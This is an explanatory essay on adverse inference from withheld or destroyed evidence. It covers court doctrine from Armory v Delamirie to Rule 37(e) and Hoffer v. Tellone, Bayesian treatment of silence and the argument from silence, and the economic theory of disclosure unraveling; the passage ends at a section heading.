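# Adverse inference from withheld evidence and the limits of unraveling

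## What does it mean to hold missing evidence against someone?

An adverse inference is the conclusion that evidence a party failed to produce would have counted against that party. Courts draw it when a litigant shreds a file or withholds a photograph. Historians reason similarly when an old chronicle omits an event, as do used-car buyers when a seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car. The same question arises when an AI developer releases a model and publishes nothing about a test it probably ran. The inference can be nearly conclusive or almost worthless, depending mostly on how likely it is that the evidence exists and how likely the silent party would have been to show it if it were favorable.

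Lawyers usually trace the rule to *Armory v Delamirie*, a July 1722 case in England's Court of King's Bench. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice, pretending to weigh it, took out the stones and told his master that it came to three halfpence. The master offered the boy the money, but he refused it and asked for the jewel back. The apprentice gave him the empty socket. When the boy sued, the court ruled that a finder may keep a thing against everyone but its rightful owner, and that the master had to answer for his apprentice. The jury still had to value a jewel that nobody in court could see. Several people in the trade testified to what a stone "of the finest water" (the clearest quality) would be worth if it fitted the socket. Chief Justice Pratt told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that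 it was of lower quality, they should "presume the strongest against him" and award the value of the best, which they did.

An English court cited *Armory v Delamirie* as recently as 2022, in a dispute over who invented bitcoin. Under the maxim that goes with it, *omnia praesumuntur contra spoliatorem*, a court should presume everything against the spoliator, meaning a party that destroys, alters or loses evidence it had a duty to preserve.

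### How evidence goes missing

The law report doesn't show what had become of the stones. In e-Discovery Team's *The Chimney Sweep Boy and the Goldsmith*, an admittedly fictionalised retelling, the apprentice throws them away by accident after the boy sues, but the original contains nothing of the kind. The goldsmith may have kept the stones or sold them. Pratt's direction applied equally to every possibility, but the possibilities differ a good deal in what they suggest about the stones' value.

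If the goldsmith still had the stones, he was withholding them and could have ended the inference at any point in the case by producing them. A party that has destroyed evidence can't undo that choice, so what matters is what it knew at the time. In the First Circuit's *Nation-Wide Check Corporation, Inc. v. Forest Hills Distributors, Inc* (1982), a failed company owed about $71,000 to a firm whose money orders it had sold. A lawyer helping to wind the company up abandoned many of its records, including every cheque from 1974, to the landlord of the storage premises. He gave storage costs as his reason, but he also had notice that the firm was claiming the money and might need those records to trace it. The appeal court let the inference stand, though Judge Breyer thought the lawyer's conduct was perhaps only weak evidence that the records would have helped the firm.

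An accident is different again. A flood that destroys an archive destroys the good documents along with the bad ones, so we can't infer from the loss what was in them. Nance (1991), in *Missing Evidence*, makes this point about careless destruction, because nothing about the contents follows from the state of mind of someone who wasn't thinking about them. Nance allows that the law may still owe the other side a remedy for its loss, but that remedy can't rest on an inference about the contents.

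Evidence may also be missing because it never existed, since nobody took the photograph or ran the test. Both innocent and guilty parties claim this. In the Second Circuit's *Mali v. Federal Insurance Company* (2013), the owners of a burned barn claimed that it had four rooms upstairs, and told their insurer that they had no photographs of that floor. Their own appraiser then testified to having seen one. Lucretia Mali replied that the appraiser was mistaken, and that the pictures showed objects later kept upstairs but photographed long before they came to the barn. The jury had to decide whether the Malis were withholding a photograph or none existed before it could infer anything from the photograph's absence.

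A party may also be at fault when the evidence doesn't exist, because a party that expects bad news can decide not to look. Nance describes a conflict in the law here, since courts dislike telling people how much to spend on gathering information but are also suspicious of anyone who conveniently let it be lost.

### Belief, penalty and burden

Pratt's direction to the jury mixes three things that can occur separately: a belief about the jewel, a penalty for keeping it, and a rule about who had to prove its value.

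Ordinary reasoning supports only the belief. Breyer wrote for the First Circuit that a party who knows a document matters and destroys it is more likely to have felt threatened by it than a party in the same position who keeps it. Applied to the goldsmith, this reasoning shows that the stones were worth something, but not that they were the best. Suppose stones of that size sold for between one pound and ten. An honest guess would fall somewhere in that range, probably not at the bottom, since people seldom steal worthless things, but Pratt's instruction would have had the jury say ten.

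Breyer concluded that the direction must instead have been meant to deter and punish, and to make the wrongdoer carry the risk of a mistaken judgment. A penalty doesn't have to be accurate about the missing evidence, but it does require wrongdoing. In *Mali*, the Second Circuit held that a judge must find misconduct before giving an adverse-inference instruction as a sanction, but not before merely explaining to jurors what they are free to infer. The trial judge had done only the latter. She told the jurors that if they found that the photograph existed, that only the Malis had it, and that nobody had satisfactorily explained its absence, they could, but didn't have to, conclude that it would have hurt the Malis' case.

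A burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Pratt's "unless" put the burden of showing that the stone was ordinary on the goldsmith, and there is a case for that even if one suspects him of nothing, because he was best placed to know. (H2O's casebook entry *Armory v. Delarimie* describes him as one of the most renowned goldsmiths of the era.) Nance argues that many so-called inferences are really devices of this sort. When both sides could have produced a witness and neither did, a court that holds the absence against the side with easier access is mostly pushing parties to bring evidence, rather than reasoning about what the witness would have said. It accepts some extra error in the present case in return for better behaviour later.

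Nearly twenty years later, Nance (2010), in *Adverse Inference About Adverse Inferences*, proposed that courts radically cut back on inviting juries to draw these inferences, because doing so involves jurors in policing how litigants behave before trial. That is the judge's job, and judges have other tools for it, such as treating a disputed issue as settled or ordering a payment. Even for those who reject the proposal, the confusion between punishing a party and judging the facts is real, and it matters outside court too. For example, someone who learns only that a jury priced the jewel at the top of the market has learned very little about what the jewel was actually worth.

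In the 1991 article, Nance separates the conclusion that a hidden document was damaging from the much less reliable conclusion that whoever hid it is in the wrong. People who are in the right are often unsure of winning, so they may hide damaging evidence too. A Massachusetts judge observed in 1850 that an innocent man under suspicion may resort to deception to escape the force of the evidence. Even the conclusion that the document was damaging can be wrong, for instance when it is embarrassing for reasons unrelated to the dispute.

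### How far silence should move a belief

The belief can be put in numbers. Suppose the truth is either bad or good for the silent party, and that any evidence would reveal which. Let *e* be the probability that the evidence exists, *h* the probability that the party hides a bad result, and *g* the probability that it hides a good one. Silence can come about in two ways: there is nothing to show, which has probability 1 − *e*, or there is something and the party hides it. If the truth is bad, the total probability of silence is 1 − *e* + *eh*. If the truth is good, it is 1 − *e* + *eg*. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of silence, which is how much more probable silence is if the truth is bad than if it is good:

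**(1 − *e* + *eh*) / (1 − *e* + *eg*)**

By Bayes's rule, the odds that the truth is bad, as they stood before the silence, get multiplied by this number.

Suppose a party certainly has the evidence (*e* = 1), hides bad results 90% of the time (*h* = 0.9), and hides good ones 30% of the time (*g* = 0.3), perhaps because they are confidential or because nobody got around to publishing them. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Someone who began at even odds should put the chance of a bad result at 75%. Someone who began at 10% should move to 25%, a substantial increase but still far short of what a finding of guilt would require.

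The ratio depends on the gap between *h* and *g*, so high secrecy alone doesn't make it large. A firm that never publishes anything has *h* = *g* = 1, which gives its silence a ratio of exactly 1, so that silence should not change anyone's mind. The same is true of the flooded archive. Breyer's remark about the party who destroys a document amounts to saying that *h* is bigger than *g*. Doubt about whether the evidence exists weakens the inference. If *h* and *g* stay the same but *e* falls to 0.5, the ratio drops from 3 to about 1.5, which raises an even prior only to 59%.

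The formula assumes that *e* is the same whether the truth is bad or good. This is false for a party that avoids running tests it expects to fail, so the absence of a test is itself a bad sign in that case.

### The argument from silence

Historians and philosophers have an older name for this pattern, the argument from silence. Someone making this argument concludes that an event probably didn't happen because a source doesn't mention it. The argument is sound to the extent that the evidence would exist if the claim were true, someone would have produced it, and we would have noticed it.

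In *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018), Milstead describes the philosopher Timothy McGrew's version of the argument from silence. McGrew asks how probable it is, if an event happened, that the author noticed it, that the author then wrote it down, and that the record survived and reached us. Multiplying the three probabilities gives roughly the chance that we would have a record if the event had happened. If each is 0.9, the product is about 0.73, and the silence raises the probability that the event didn't happen from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, the silence raises it to less than 60%. Because the probabilities multiply, an argument can be weak overall even when every step is fairly probable.

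An argument from silence is weaker when the silence is second-hand. Milstead's main example is the Victorian critic Walter Cassels, who argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius never reports Papias mentioning them. This argument involves two authors, so it depends on six probabilities instead of three. If each is 0.6, an even prior rises only to about 51%. These inputs are guesses, and nobody can measure them for a one-off event, but they are useful for working out how confident one would have to be at each step for the conclusion to hold.

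Everyday versions tend to fail at the middle step. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, whose work on this includes *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), describes in the Illinois Times a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades. If it had, the friend said, he would have heard. It had fallen, but news outlets had given it little coverage. The same reasoning works for a sports fan who takes the lack of news to mean that the team hasn't traded its star player, because reporters would cover such a trade widely.

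The motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence," which Stephens (2011) examines in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, is too strong. By Bayes's rule, if a claim makes some piece of evidence more likely to turn up, then the absence of that evidence counts against the claim at least a little. The motto is still a fair warning that it may count very little.

The formula above leaves out the third condition, that we would have noticed the evidence, but it is easy to add. If an observer spots a published result only half the time, the ratio changes as if *e* were halved, so a careless search weakens the inference just as much as doubt about whether the evidence exists. In the worked case, the result is again 59% instead of 75%.

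### When silence is a choice

The goldsmith was trying to win something by withholding evidence, unlike Eusebius when he left Papias out. Economists describe cases like the goldsmith's with an *informed party* (the goldsmith), who may hold evidence and decides whether to show it, and an *observer* (the jury), who must judge from what is shown.

They also usually assume *verifiable evidence*, which its holder can show or hide but not fake, such as an authenticated test result. The jewel only partly qualifies. A goldsmith who wanted to pay less could have produced a cheaper stone, and the jury's main protection was that the stone had to fit the socket. When evidence is easy to fake, producing it proves little, so there is less reason to hold silence against anyone.

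An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by acting differently and the beliefs fit the behaviour. The concept matters here because *h* and *g* depend on how observers treat silence, so they are not fixed facts about a person. Once a goldsmith knows that the jury will price a missing jewel as the finest, he saves money by producing any stone that is merely decent. If he produces nothing, then either the stone is very fine or he no longer has it. Pratt's presumption went well beyond the evidence when he announced it, but it becomes more accurate because people respond to it. The same reasoning, applied to every grade of stone, leads to what economists call unraveling, in which everyone who has anything better than the worst to show shows it.

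## When do courts presume that missing evidence was unfavourable?

Modern courts require more than Chief Justice Pratt did in *Armory v Delamirie* before they hold missing evidence against a party. In the United States, where most of the argument has taken place, a party that wants an adverse inference over lost evidence usually has to show that its opponent controlled the evidence and had a duty to preserve it, that the evidence was relevant, and that the opponent lost it in a blameworthy state of mind. Relevance and state of mind are the harder elements to prove, because the court cannot read the lost document or directly observe what the person who deleted it was thinking.

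### Control, duty and relevance

A court can presume that missing evidence was unfavourable to a party that had control of it, even if someone else possessed it. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal Judicature, describes a case in which a company called NTL went bankrupt while investors were suing it for fraud. Two companies came out of the bankruptcy. One took on the lawsuit, and the other took the business and all the documents, then wiped out much of the electronic material during a computer upgrade. The court drew the inference against the first company because it had a contractual right to get the files, and because the court thought it unfair to let a corporate reorganisation defeat the investors' requests for documents.

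The duty to preserve evidence can come from a statute or a company's own retention policy, but it mostly arises because a lawsuit is under way or reasonably foreseeable. *Linking the Culpability and Circumstantial Evidence Requirements for the Spoliation Inference* (Dropkin, 2002) stresses that the duty extends only to what is reasonable. It cites a New York case in which a utility pole fell on a car and injured the people inside. An emergency crew cut the pole into four-foot sections to clear the road, which destroyed the best evidence of why it had fallen. The lower court ruled for the injured people without a trial, but an appeal court reversed the ruling because it didn't expect a crew dealing with a danger to the public to save the pole for a lawsuit.

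Relevance is fairly easy to show for physical objects. In another of Dropkin's cases, *Vodusek v. Bayliner Marine Corp.* (1995), a boat exploded and fatally burned its owner, and his widow sued the manufacturer and the dealer. Her expert, with help from the family, used a chain saw and a sledgehammer to take the boat apart, and destroyed the area on which his theory of the explosion depended. That area was clearly relevant, although nobody could now say which side it would have supported. The judge told the jurors that if they found a breach of duty, they could assume the lost evidence would have hurt the widow's case. They found for the defendants.

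A deleted email is harder, because the other side may never have seen it. Courts therefore often use the deleter's state of mind as a clue to the contents. Scheindlin and Orr (2014), in *The Adverse Inference Instruction After Revised Rule 37(e)*, argue that this is the only reason for a rule of evidence to care about blame at all. (Scheindlin was then a federal judge known for her rulings on electronic evidence, and Orr had been her law clerk.)

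### Witnesses who never appear

A separate rule applies when evidence still exists and a party could bring it to court but doesn't. Most often, that evidence is a witness. The US Supreme Court gave the classic statement of the rule in *Graves v. United States* (1893), a murder case in which the prosecutor drew attention to the defendant's failure to bring his wife to court, where a witness might have identified her. In the passage that Nance quotes, the Court said that if a party has it "peculiarly within his power" to produce witnesses who could shed light on the matter, his failure to do so creates a presumption that their testimony would have been unfavourable. The justices nevertheless overturned the conviction. The law at the time did not let a wife testify for or against her husband in such a case, so her absence did not indicate what she would have said.

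The missing-witness rule doesn't require a duty to preserve evidence, or much inquiry into anyone's state of mind, because the silent party can end the inference by calling the witness. It does require that the witness be "peculiarly" within that party's power to call. When both sides could have called the witness, Nance finds that American courts split three ways. Some hold the absence against the party the witness would normally favour, some against the party with easier access, and some against the party with the burden of proof. Only the first approach involves a guess about the testimony. Maine's highest court abandoned the inference in 1985, at least for missing witnesses in criminal cases, where the defendant's right to silence complicates it further.

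Australian courts use a modest version of this inference, called the rule in *Jones v Dunkel* after a 1959 decision of the High Court of Australia. Two trucks had collided, killing one of the drivers. His widow sued, and the surviving driver did not testify. The High Court held that the jury could take this into account. Under the rule, a jury may infer from a witness's unexplained absence that his evidence would not have helped the party that failed to call him, which is weaker than inferring that it would have hurt that party. The absence cannot fill a gap in the other side's case, but it can make a jury more confident in a conclusion that other evidence already supports.

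English judges have gone further in refusing to turn adverse inference into a doctrine. In the UK Supreme Court case *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021), a Nigerian-born postman with computing qualifications sued for race discrimination after unsuccessfully applying for more than 30 management and IT jobs within Royal Mail. The company called two managers who knew how its recruitment generally worked, but nobody who had rejected his applications. Efobi argued that the employment tribunal should have held this against Royal Mail. Lord Leggatt, writing for a unanimous court, thought that earlier cases risked being too technical about something that ought to be "just a matter of ordinary rationality". He said a tribunal should consider whether the witness was available, what the witness could reasonably be expected to know, what other evidence there was on the point, and how much the point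 mattered.

Leggatt then asked what the tribunal was supposed to have inferred. Efobi's lawyers proposed that the successful candidates were of a different race and that the recruiters had known Efobi's race. On the first inference, Leggatt saw no reason to expect an employer to call witnesses in case they remembered something useful to the other side. On the second, the recruiters had been sifting thousands of applications, and the tribunal had found no reason to believe that they had looked at Efobi's place of birth. Even with both inferences in his favour, Efobi would have shown only that people of different races had been treated differently, which could have happened for many reasons.

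Leggatt's demand for a precise inference is useful anywhere. It is hard to say exactly what Royal Mail's failure to call the recruiters proves, even though it sounds damning. But their absence might have mattered a great deal if Efobi had first produced enough evidence of discrimination. British equality law would then have required Royal Mail to prove an innocent reason, and it would have struggled to do so without the people who made the decisions. The EU's Product Liability Directive puts similar pressure on manufacturers that fail to disclose evidence. In both cases, a party that doesn't produce evidence can lose without the court having to guess what the evidence contained.

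### Does carelessness count?

Missouri capped railway freight rates in 1905 and 1907. The railroads fought the laws in court, charged more in the meantime, and lost in the Supreme Court in 1913. When their customers sought refunds, at least some of the railroads had thrown out the records for several of the years in question while clearing their files. One railroad would have needed more than 11 miles of shelving to keep them all, according to testimony reported by Maguire and Vincent in *Admissions Implied from Spoliation or Related Conduct*. The official who heard the claims found that the railroads had been negligent but had not meant to hide anything, and he still presumed that the missing records were unfavourable to them. In 1933 a federal judge overruled him, holding that the presumption required fraud and noting that the customers had once had paperwork of their own. Maguire and Vincent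 read scores of opinions and found none that deliberately treated mere carelessness as an admission.

Some later courts were less strict. A federal court in New York reasoned in 1991 that losing a document harms a party equally whether the other side acted in bad faith or was careless. In *Residential Funding Corp. v. DeGeorge Fin. Corp* (2002), a dispute over evidence that one company had failed to produce, the Second Circuit accepted negligence as a sufficiently culpable state of mind. It treated whether the evidence was unfavourable to that company as a separate question. According to the summary on FindLaw, gross negligence or bad faith would ordinarily be enough to support a finding that it was. By 2014, Scheindlin and Orr counted about half of the federal appeals courts as requiring bad faith, while others accepted ordinary negligence and several required something in between.

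Companies complained that they were saving everything for fear of a ruinous sanction. Scheindlin and Orr thought the fear was exaggerated, citing a survey that found only 230 federal cases with sanctions over electronic evidence up to 2009. By comparison, plaintiffs filed 284,604 civil cases in federal district courts in 2013 alone. But a rare sanction can frighten a company if it's likely to decide the case, and 57% of the cases with sanctions for lost electronic evidence involved an adverse-inference instruction.

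The committee that drafts the federal rules of civil procedure first proposed a new standard for all kinds of evidence. After a consultation that drew 2,345 comments, it narrowed the proposal to electronic information, and the result, Rule 37(e), took effect in December 2015. It applies only if a party should have preserved the information for litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and thereby lost it, and if nobody can restore or replace it. A flood in a well-run computer room therefore falls outside the rule altogether. For losses that fall inside it, there are two tiers:

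| | What the court must find | What the court may do |
|---|---|---|
| **First tier** | The loss prejudiced another party | Order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as excluding some of the careless party's evidence or letting the jury hear about the loss |
| **Second tier** | The party acted with intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation | Presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case, or enter judgment by default |

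The second tier doesn't require a separate finding of prejudice, because the drafters thought that intent to deprive was good evidence that the information would have helped the other side. They expressly rejected *Residential Funding*. In their explanatory note, reprinted in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*, they argue that even gross negligence "does not logically support" an adverse inference. Carelessly lost information may have favoured either party, and presuming that it was unfavourable to the party that lost it may change a trial's outcome in a way that the information itself never would have.

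The first half of this argument holds only if carelessness destroys helpful and harmful records at the same rate, as a flood does. But people take more care of papers they expect to need, which is why Judge Breyer saw at least some significance in the abandoned cheques in *Nation-Wide Check*. More importantly, courts can't reliably tell carelessness from deliberate destruction disguised as carelessness. Suppose carelessness destroys one in twenty records regardless of content, and disguised destruction removes another one in twenty of the harmful ones. Harmful records then go missing twice as often as helpful ones, a likelihood ratio of 2, so someone who began at even odds should put the chance that a lost record was harmful at 67%. These rates are invented, but any amount of disguised destruction pushes the ratio above 1.

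The second half holds up better. A ratio of 2 justifies a small shift in the jury's view, but a jury that hears a judge talk about lost evidence may shift much further. Scheindlin herself had written in a 2003 ruling that an adverse-inference instruction often ends the litigation because the party it is given against can't overcome it. If jurors do react that strongly, withholding the instruction in cases of carelessness could easily produce fewer wrong verdicts, even though it throws away some information. That claim about how jurors behave needs data, but the drafters' note supports it only with logic.

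Their argument also doesn't fully justify drawing the line at intent to deprive. A party may know its system is deleting relevant messages and let it continue because stopping it would be a nuisance, which is more than carelessness but less than intent to deprive. The lost messages were probably less favourable to it than average, since it would have had a reason to save helpful ones. Yet under the rule it is in the same position as a party that simply forgot.

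### A missing taser video

For almost a decade after the amendment, the Second Circuit sometimes referred to its old standard in cases about electronic evidence. It settled which standard applied in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), where the allegedly missing video may never have existed.

Police in Yonkers, New York, arrested Richard Hoffer in November 2016. He testified that an officer tased him twice in the lower back while he lay face down and other officers kicked and punched him.

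The officer, Trevor Goff, said instead that he first fired the taser from about ten feet away while Hoffer was struggling with two officers, and then pressed it against Hoffer's back for five seconds because Hoffer seemed about to get up and run. A video of the first use might have shown who was right.

Goff testified that every use of the taser generates a video, but that he had seen only the second video because the first "had somehow been overwritten". The taser's log showed a single eight-second use during the arrest. Hoffer's girlfriend testified that at the police station she saw another officer holding a USB drive and heard the officer say, "It shows everything that we did and nothing that he did."

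Hoffer's lawyer asked for an adverse-inference instruction, but the trial judge refused because he wasn't convinced that a first video had ever existed. He thought the first use of the taser might not have triggered a recording, or both uses might have fallen within the same eight seconds. Goff had shown no sign of knowing how the department stored its videos, so his use of the word "overwritten" was weak evidence that a first video had existed. The judge also found a cover-up implausible because the officers had openly testified that the taser was used twice. He let Hoffer's lawyer raise the missing video in closing argument. The jury at first couldn't agree about two of the officers, but eventually found for all of them.

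On appeal, the Second Circuit held that intent to deprive was required, and that neither negligent nor knowing loss was enough. But Hoffer won on the standard of proof. Some trial judges had required "clear and convincing" evidence of intent, while the appeal court required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that intent is more likely than not. This is the usual standard in civil cases, and the judges reasoned that intent is already hard enough to prove because the proof is often circumstantial. They also held that a trial judge may decide the question of intent without the jury, which Allman (2024) describes as the practice of most courts.

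None of this helped Hoffer. The trial judge doubted both that the evidence existed and that anyone had hidden it. Either doubt alone would have moved the likelihood ratio closer to 1 and so weakened the inference. The girlfriend's testimony was the best evidence of intent, but the judge was entitled to disbelieve her. The remark she reported could also have been about the video that survived.

The decision left *Residential Funding* in force for evidence that isn't electronic. If the Yonkers police had lost a paper logbook, negligence might still have satisfied the state-of-mind requirement in the same court. Both standards can apply to the same document. The Judicature article gives the hypothetical example of a party that tries to destroy an electronic file and its printout, but the other side gets copies of both from somebody else. The electronic file isn't "lost", so Rule 37(e) provides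 no remedy, but a court could still punish the attempt to destroy the printout. There's no obvious reason why the inference should be stronger for paper.

### What judges tell juries

An adverse-inference instruction can be permissive or mandatory. A permissive instruction lets jurors conclude that the missing evidence was unfavourable and decide how much weight to give that conclusion. A mandatory one requires them to presume it was unfavourable unless the party that lost it persuades them otherwise. A judge can go further and order the jury to accept certain facts as true, which is harsher than either instruction. State courts sometimes base the instruction on the party's conduct. In Nevada, intentional destruction leads to a presumption and unintentional loss only to an inference, according to LexPlug's *Bass-Davis v. Davis*.

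Rule 37(e) requires intent to deprive for both mild and severe instructions. Scheindlin and Orr object to treating the two alike, and they argue that the rule's first tier still leaves room for an instruction like the one in *Mali*, the case of the burned barn. That reading is difficult to reconcile with the drafters' note, which extends the intent requirement to any instruction that permits jurors to infer from the loss that the information was unfavourable. Without that intent, a judge may let jurors hear about the loss and tell them to consider it along with everything else, but may not tell them that they can draw this inference. *Mali* is safer to rely on where a party may still have the photograph, because the drafters did not change the traditional instructions about evidence in a party's possession.

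Scheindlin and Orr would rather shift the burden of proof. Under their proposal, once a party shows that its opponent lost relevant evidence it had a duty to preserve, the opponent must show that the evidence wouldn't have helped or that an adequate replacement exists. If the opponent instead shows that it was not at fault, the burden moves back. The jury then gets a permissive instruction that implies no wrongdoing. This is a sensible approach when neither side can prove what was in a lost file, but it depends on jurors treating the instruction as neutral. The Texas Supreme Court doubted in 2014 that they would, warning that such instructions can lead to verdicts based on the parties' conduct instead of the facts.

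### Inference or punishment?

Nance objects to using the adverse inference as a punishment. When a party destroys evidence in a case it deserved to win, the law has to respond, because otherwise litigants could decide for themselves what a court sees. But an adverse inference against that party makes the wrong verdict more likely. Losing the case is also not always enough of a penalty for a party that deserved to lose. If it was going to lose anyway, it risks nothing by destroying the evidence and may get away with it. Nance concludes that the law has an interest in honest procedure that is separate from who should win, and that judges, not juries, should protect it.

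An adverse inference is also a badly calibrated punishment. For the same misconduct, it may decide a close case but have no effect on the outcome of a lopsided one. A judge who orders a payment can at least choose the amount.

The usual reply is deterrence. Sanchirico (2004), in *Evidence Tampering*, argues that trials help the law influence everyday behaviour as well as establish what happened. On this view, some inaccuracy in a verdict may be acceptable if it leads everyone who hears about it to behave better. Suppose that an incriminating memo would cost a company $1 million if the court saw it, and that courts catch half of the companies that destroy such memos. If the court correctly infers what the memo said, a company that gets caught loses the same $1 million, so destroying the memo cuts its average loss to $500,000. To remove the temptation, getting caught has to cost at least $2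 million, which is more than the contents of the memo could justify.

So deterrence requires something harsher than an accurate inference. But the extra penalty need not distort the jury's view of the facts, since an accurate inference plus a $1 million payment would deter just as well. Nance, like Scheindlin and Orr, prefers to punish with monetary sanctions. They disagree about whether jurors can be trusted to decide what the missing evidence probably contained.

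Maguire and Vincent noted that a Washington State court had once thought a substantial contempt fine sufficient, but objected that a fine does nothing for the opponent who has lost the evidence. Even a payment to the opponent is a poor substitute if the missing record would have won them the case. Sometimes a court can protect the opponent without guessing what the missing evidence contained. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), a man sued General Motors over an alleged defect in a car that was gone, perhaps through negligence, before the company could examine it. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of his claim because the company could no longer defend itself, and it didn't need to decide what the car would have shown.

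## Why would anyone with good evidence stay silent?

Under certain conditions, nobody would. Courts tell jurors when they may hold missing evidence against a party, but buyers and investors can do so on their own. A seller who expects this has every reason to show good evidence. Around 1980, economists proved that the same pressure can lead sellers to disclose almost all the bad evidence too. This result, called unraveling, is the strongest argument for treating silence as an admission. It depends on half a dozen assumptions, and when one of them fails, silence can be much weaker evidence that a seller is hiding something bad.

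Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, derived an early version of the unraveling result from a model in which the informed party could only disclose or withhold. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, extended it to sellers who can also make vague but true statements. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave a game-theoretic version in which a salesman can report or conceal each piece of data about his product but can't misreport it.

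### Five levels of quality

Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The seller has a certificate that proves the level, and buyers pay £1 for each level of quality they expect. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect the average level and offer £3. Sellers at levels 4 and 5 then do better by showing their certificates. The sellers who are still silent are at levels 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the level-3 seller now does better by showing the certificate too.

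| Levels still silent | What buyers expect from silence | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

These rounds don't actually have to take place, so a level-2 seller who can follow the reasoning to the end shows the certificate immediately. Only the level-1 seller gains nothing by showing it, since buyers will pay £1 either way.

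On a continuous scale, each round of disclosure prompts another, so the process keeps approaching the bottom without reaching it. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, uses the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 disclose, an employer should expect a silent student to have a 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then discloses, which lowers the expectation to 2.45, and the next round lowers it to 2.225, halving its distance from 2.0 each time.

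For the general proof, let *s* be the quality that buyers expect from a silent seller. Sellers with quality above *s* disclose, so every silent seller has quality *s* or lower. If buyers' beliefs are correct, the silent sellers' average quality is also *s*, which is possible only if they all have quality *s*. This must be the lowest possible quality, because any seller with lower quality would also have stayed silent and lowered the average. If nobody is silent, buyers must still expect the lowest quality from silence, because otherwise the lowest-quality seller would gain by staying silent.

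Economists call it *pooling* when parties with different evidence behave alike, so that observers can't tell them apart. The proof shows that a pool of silent sellers can't last, because the sellers with the best evidence always gain by disclosing it.

In Grossman's example, sellers can't pool by being vague instead of silent. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller can make any true statement about the number. "At least six" is true of a box with 60 apples, but a seller with 60 would earn more by saying "at least 60". Buyers therefore take "at least six" to mean exactly six, and silence to mean an empty box.

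Milgrom's proof deals with silence and vagueness together. A salesman can always show everything and have the buyer judge his product correctly, so in equilibrium he never accepts a lower judgement than the product deserves. But a buyer whose beliefs are correct can't overrate products on average. In the five-level example, the buyer's judgements have to average 3, because the true qualities do. Since the buyer never underrates a product, overrating any would push the average above 3, so every judgement must be right.

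If the evidence certainly exists (*e* = 1) and nobody hides a good result (*g* = 0), the denominator of the likelihood ratio of silence is zero, and silence proves that the result is bad. Chief Justice Pratt told the jury to presume the worst about the missing jewel. Under these conditions that presumption is correct, and it requires neither a duty to preserve evidence nor a finding of bad faith.

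### What the result depends on

The evidence has to be verifiable, or a level-1 seller could forge a level-5 certificate. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a third party can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. But the proof doesn't have to be exact. *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* (Mathis, 2008) shows that full disclosure can still be an equilibrium if each seller can prove only that the quality is *at least* as high as it really is. A level-4 seller needs to rule out levels 1 to 3 but not level 5, because no level-5 seller wants buyers to think the product is a 4.

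When sellers can't prove quality, a warranty may serve as evidence instead. Suppose a machine is worth £1,000 to a buyer if it works and £400 if it breaks down. A warranty that pays £600 for a breakdown leaves the buyer equally well off either way, so the buyer no longer needs to know how reliable the machine is. The warranty costs an average of £60 per machine for a seller whose machines fail 10% of the time, and £300 for one whose machines fail half the time. The seller of bad machines therefore saves much more by cutting the warranty, and Grossman shows that buyers should be suspicious of anything less than full cover, just as they would be of missing evidence. This assumes that buyers' carelessness doesn't cause breakdowns. If it does, even an excellent seller might have reason to limit the cover.

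Full unraveling also requires that showing the evidence be free. If showing a certificate cost more than it added to the price, a seller with a decent product would withhold it, and buyers could no longer infer that a silent seller had the worst product.

For unraveling to occur, observers must know that the evidence exists. This condition is probably the one that fails most often in practice, and without it a seller hiding a bad certificate can pass for one who never had a certificate. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom assumes even more, since his buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested relaxing this assumption by making the number of items the salesman holds random and impossible to verify, but he didn't pursue the idea.

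The theorem assumes that every informed party wants observers to think better of it. A level-5 seller who doesn't care what buyers think, or who has already sold everything, has no reason to disclose. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on what "better" means. A winemaker who proves how sweet a wine is will please some drinkers and put off others, so drinkers can't infer the sweetness of a wine from the winemaker's silence. If every drinker preferred sweet wine, they could infer from silence that the wine was dry.

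Finally, observers have to be sceptical. Milgrom's game has another equilibrium in which the buyer plans to ignore whatever the salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful, and neither can gain by changing course alone. Milgrom rules this out by requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to any report the salesman could make, including one the buyer never expected. It seems reasonable to require that a buyer who sees a level-5 certificate won't treat the product as average.

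It is less obvious that a buyer will draw the full conclusion from a missing certificate. Grossman stresses that his buyers need no past experience with the seller, because they can work out what silence means from the seller's motives alone. In the five-level example, they have to reason through several steps, which is a lot to expect of someone buying a box of apples. Laboratory experiments have tested whether people manage it. If buyers stop at the first step and go on paying £3 for a box without a certificate, sellers at levels 1 and 2 can overcharge them indefinitely.

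If all the conditions hold, a law that requires sellers to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying. Grossman wanted to compare these two laws, and he chose a hard case for his result: a monopolist who would never deal with the buyer again. With competition, good sellers have an obvious reason to set themselves apart. But the result is a poor argument against disclosure laws in general, because it applies only where silence would have been informative without the law.

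### When the informed party doesn't always want "more"

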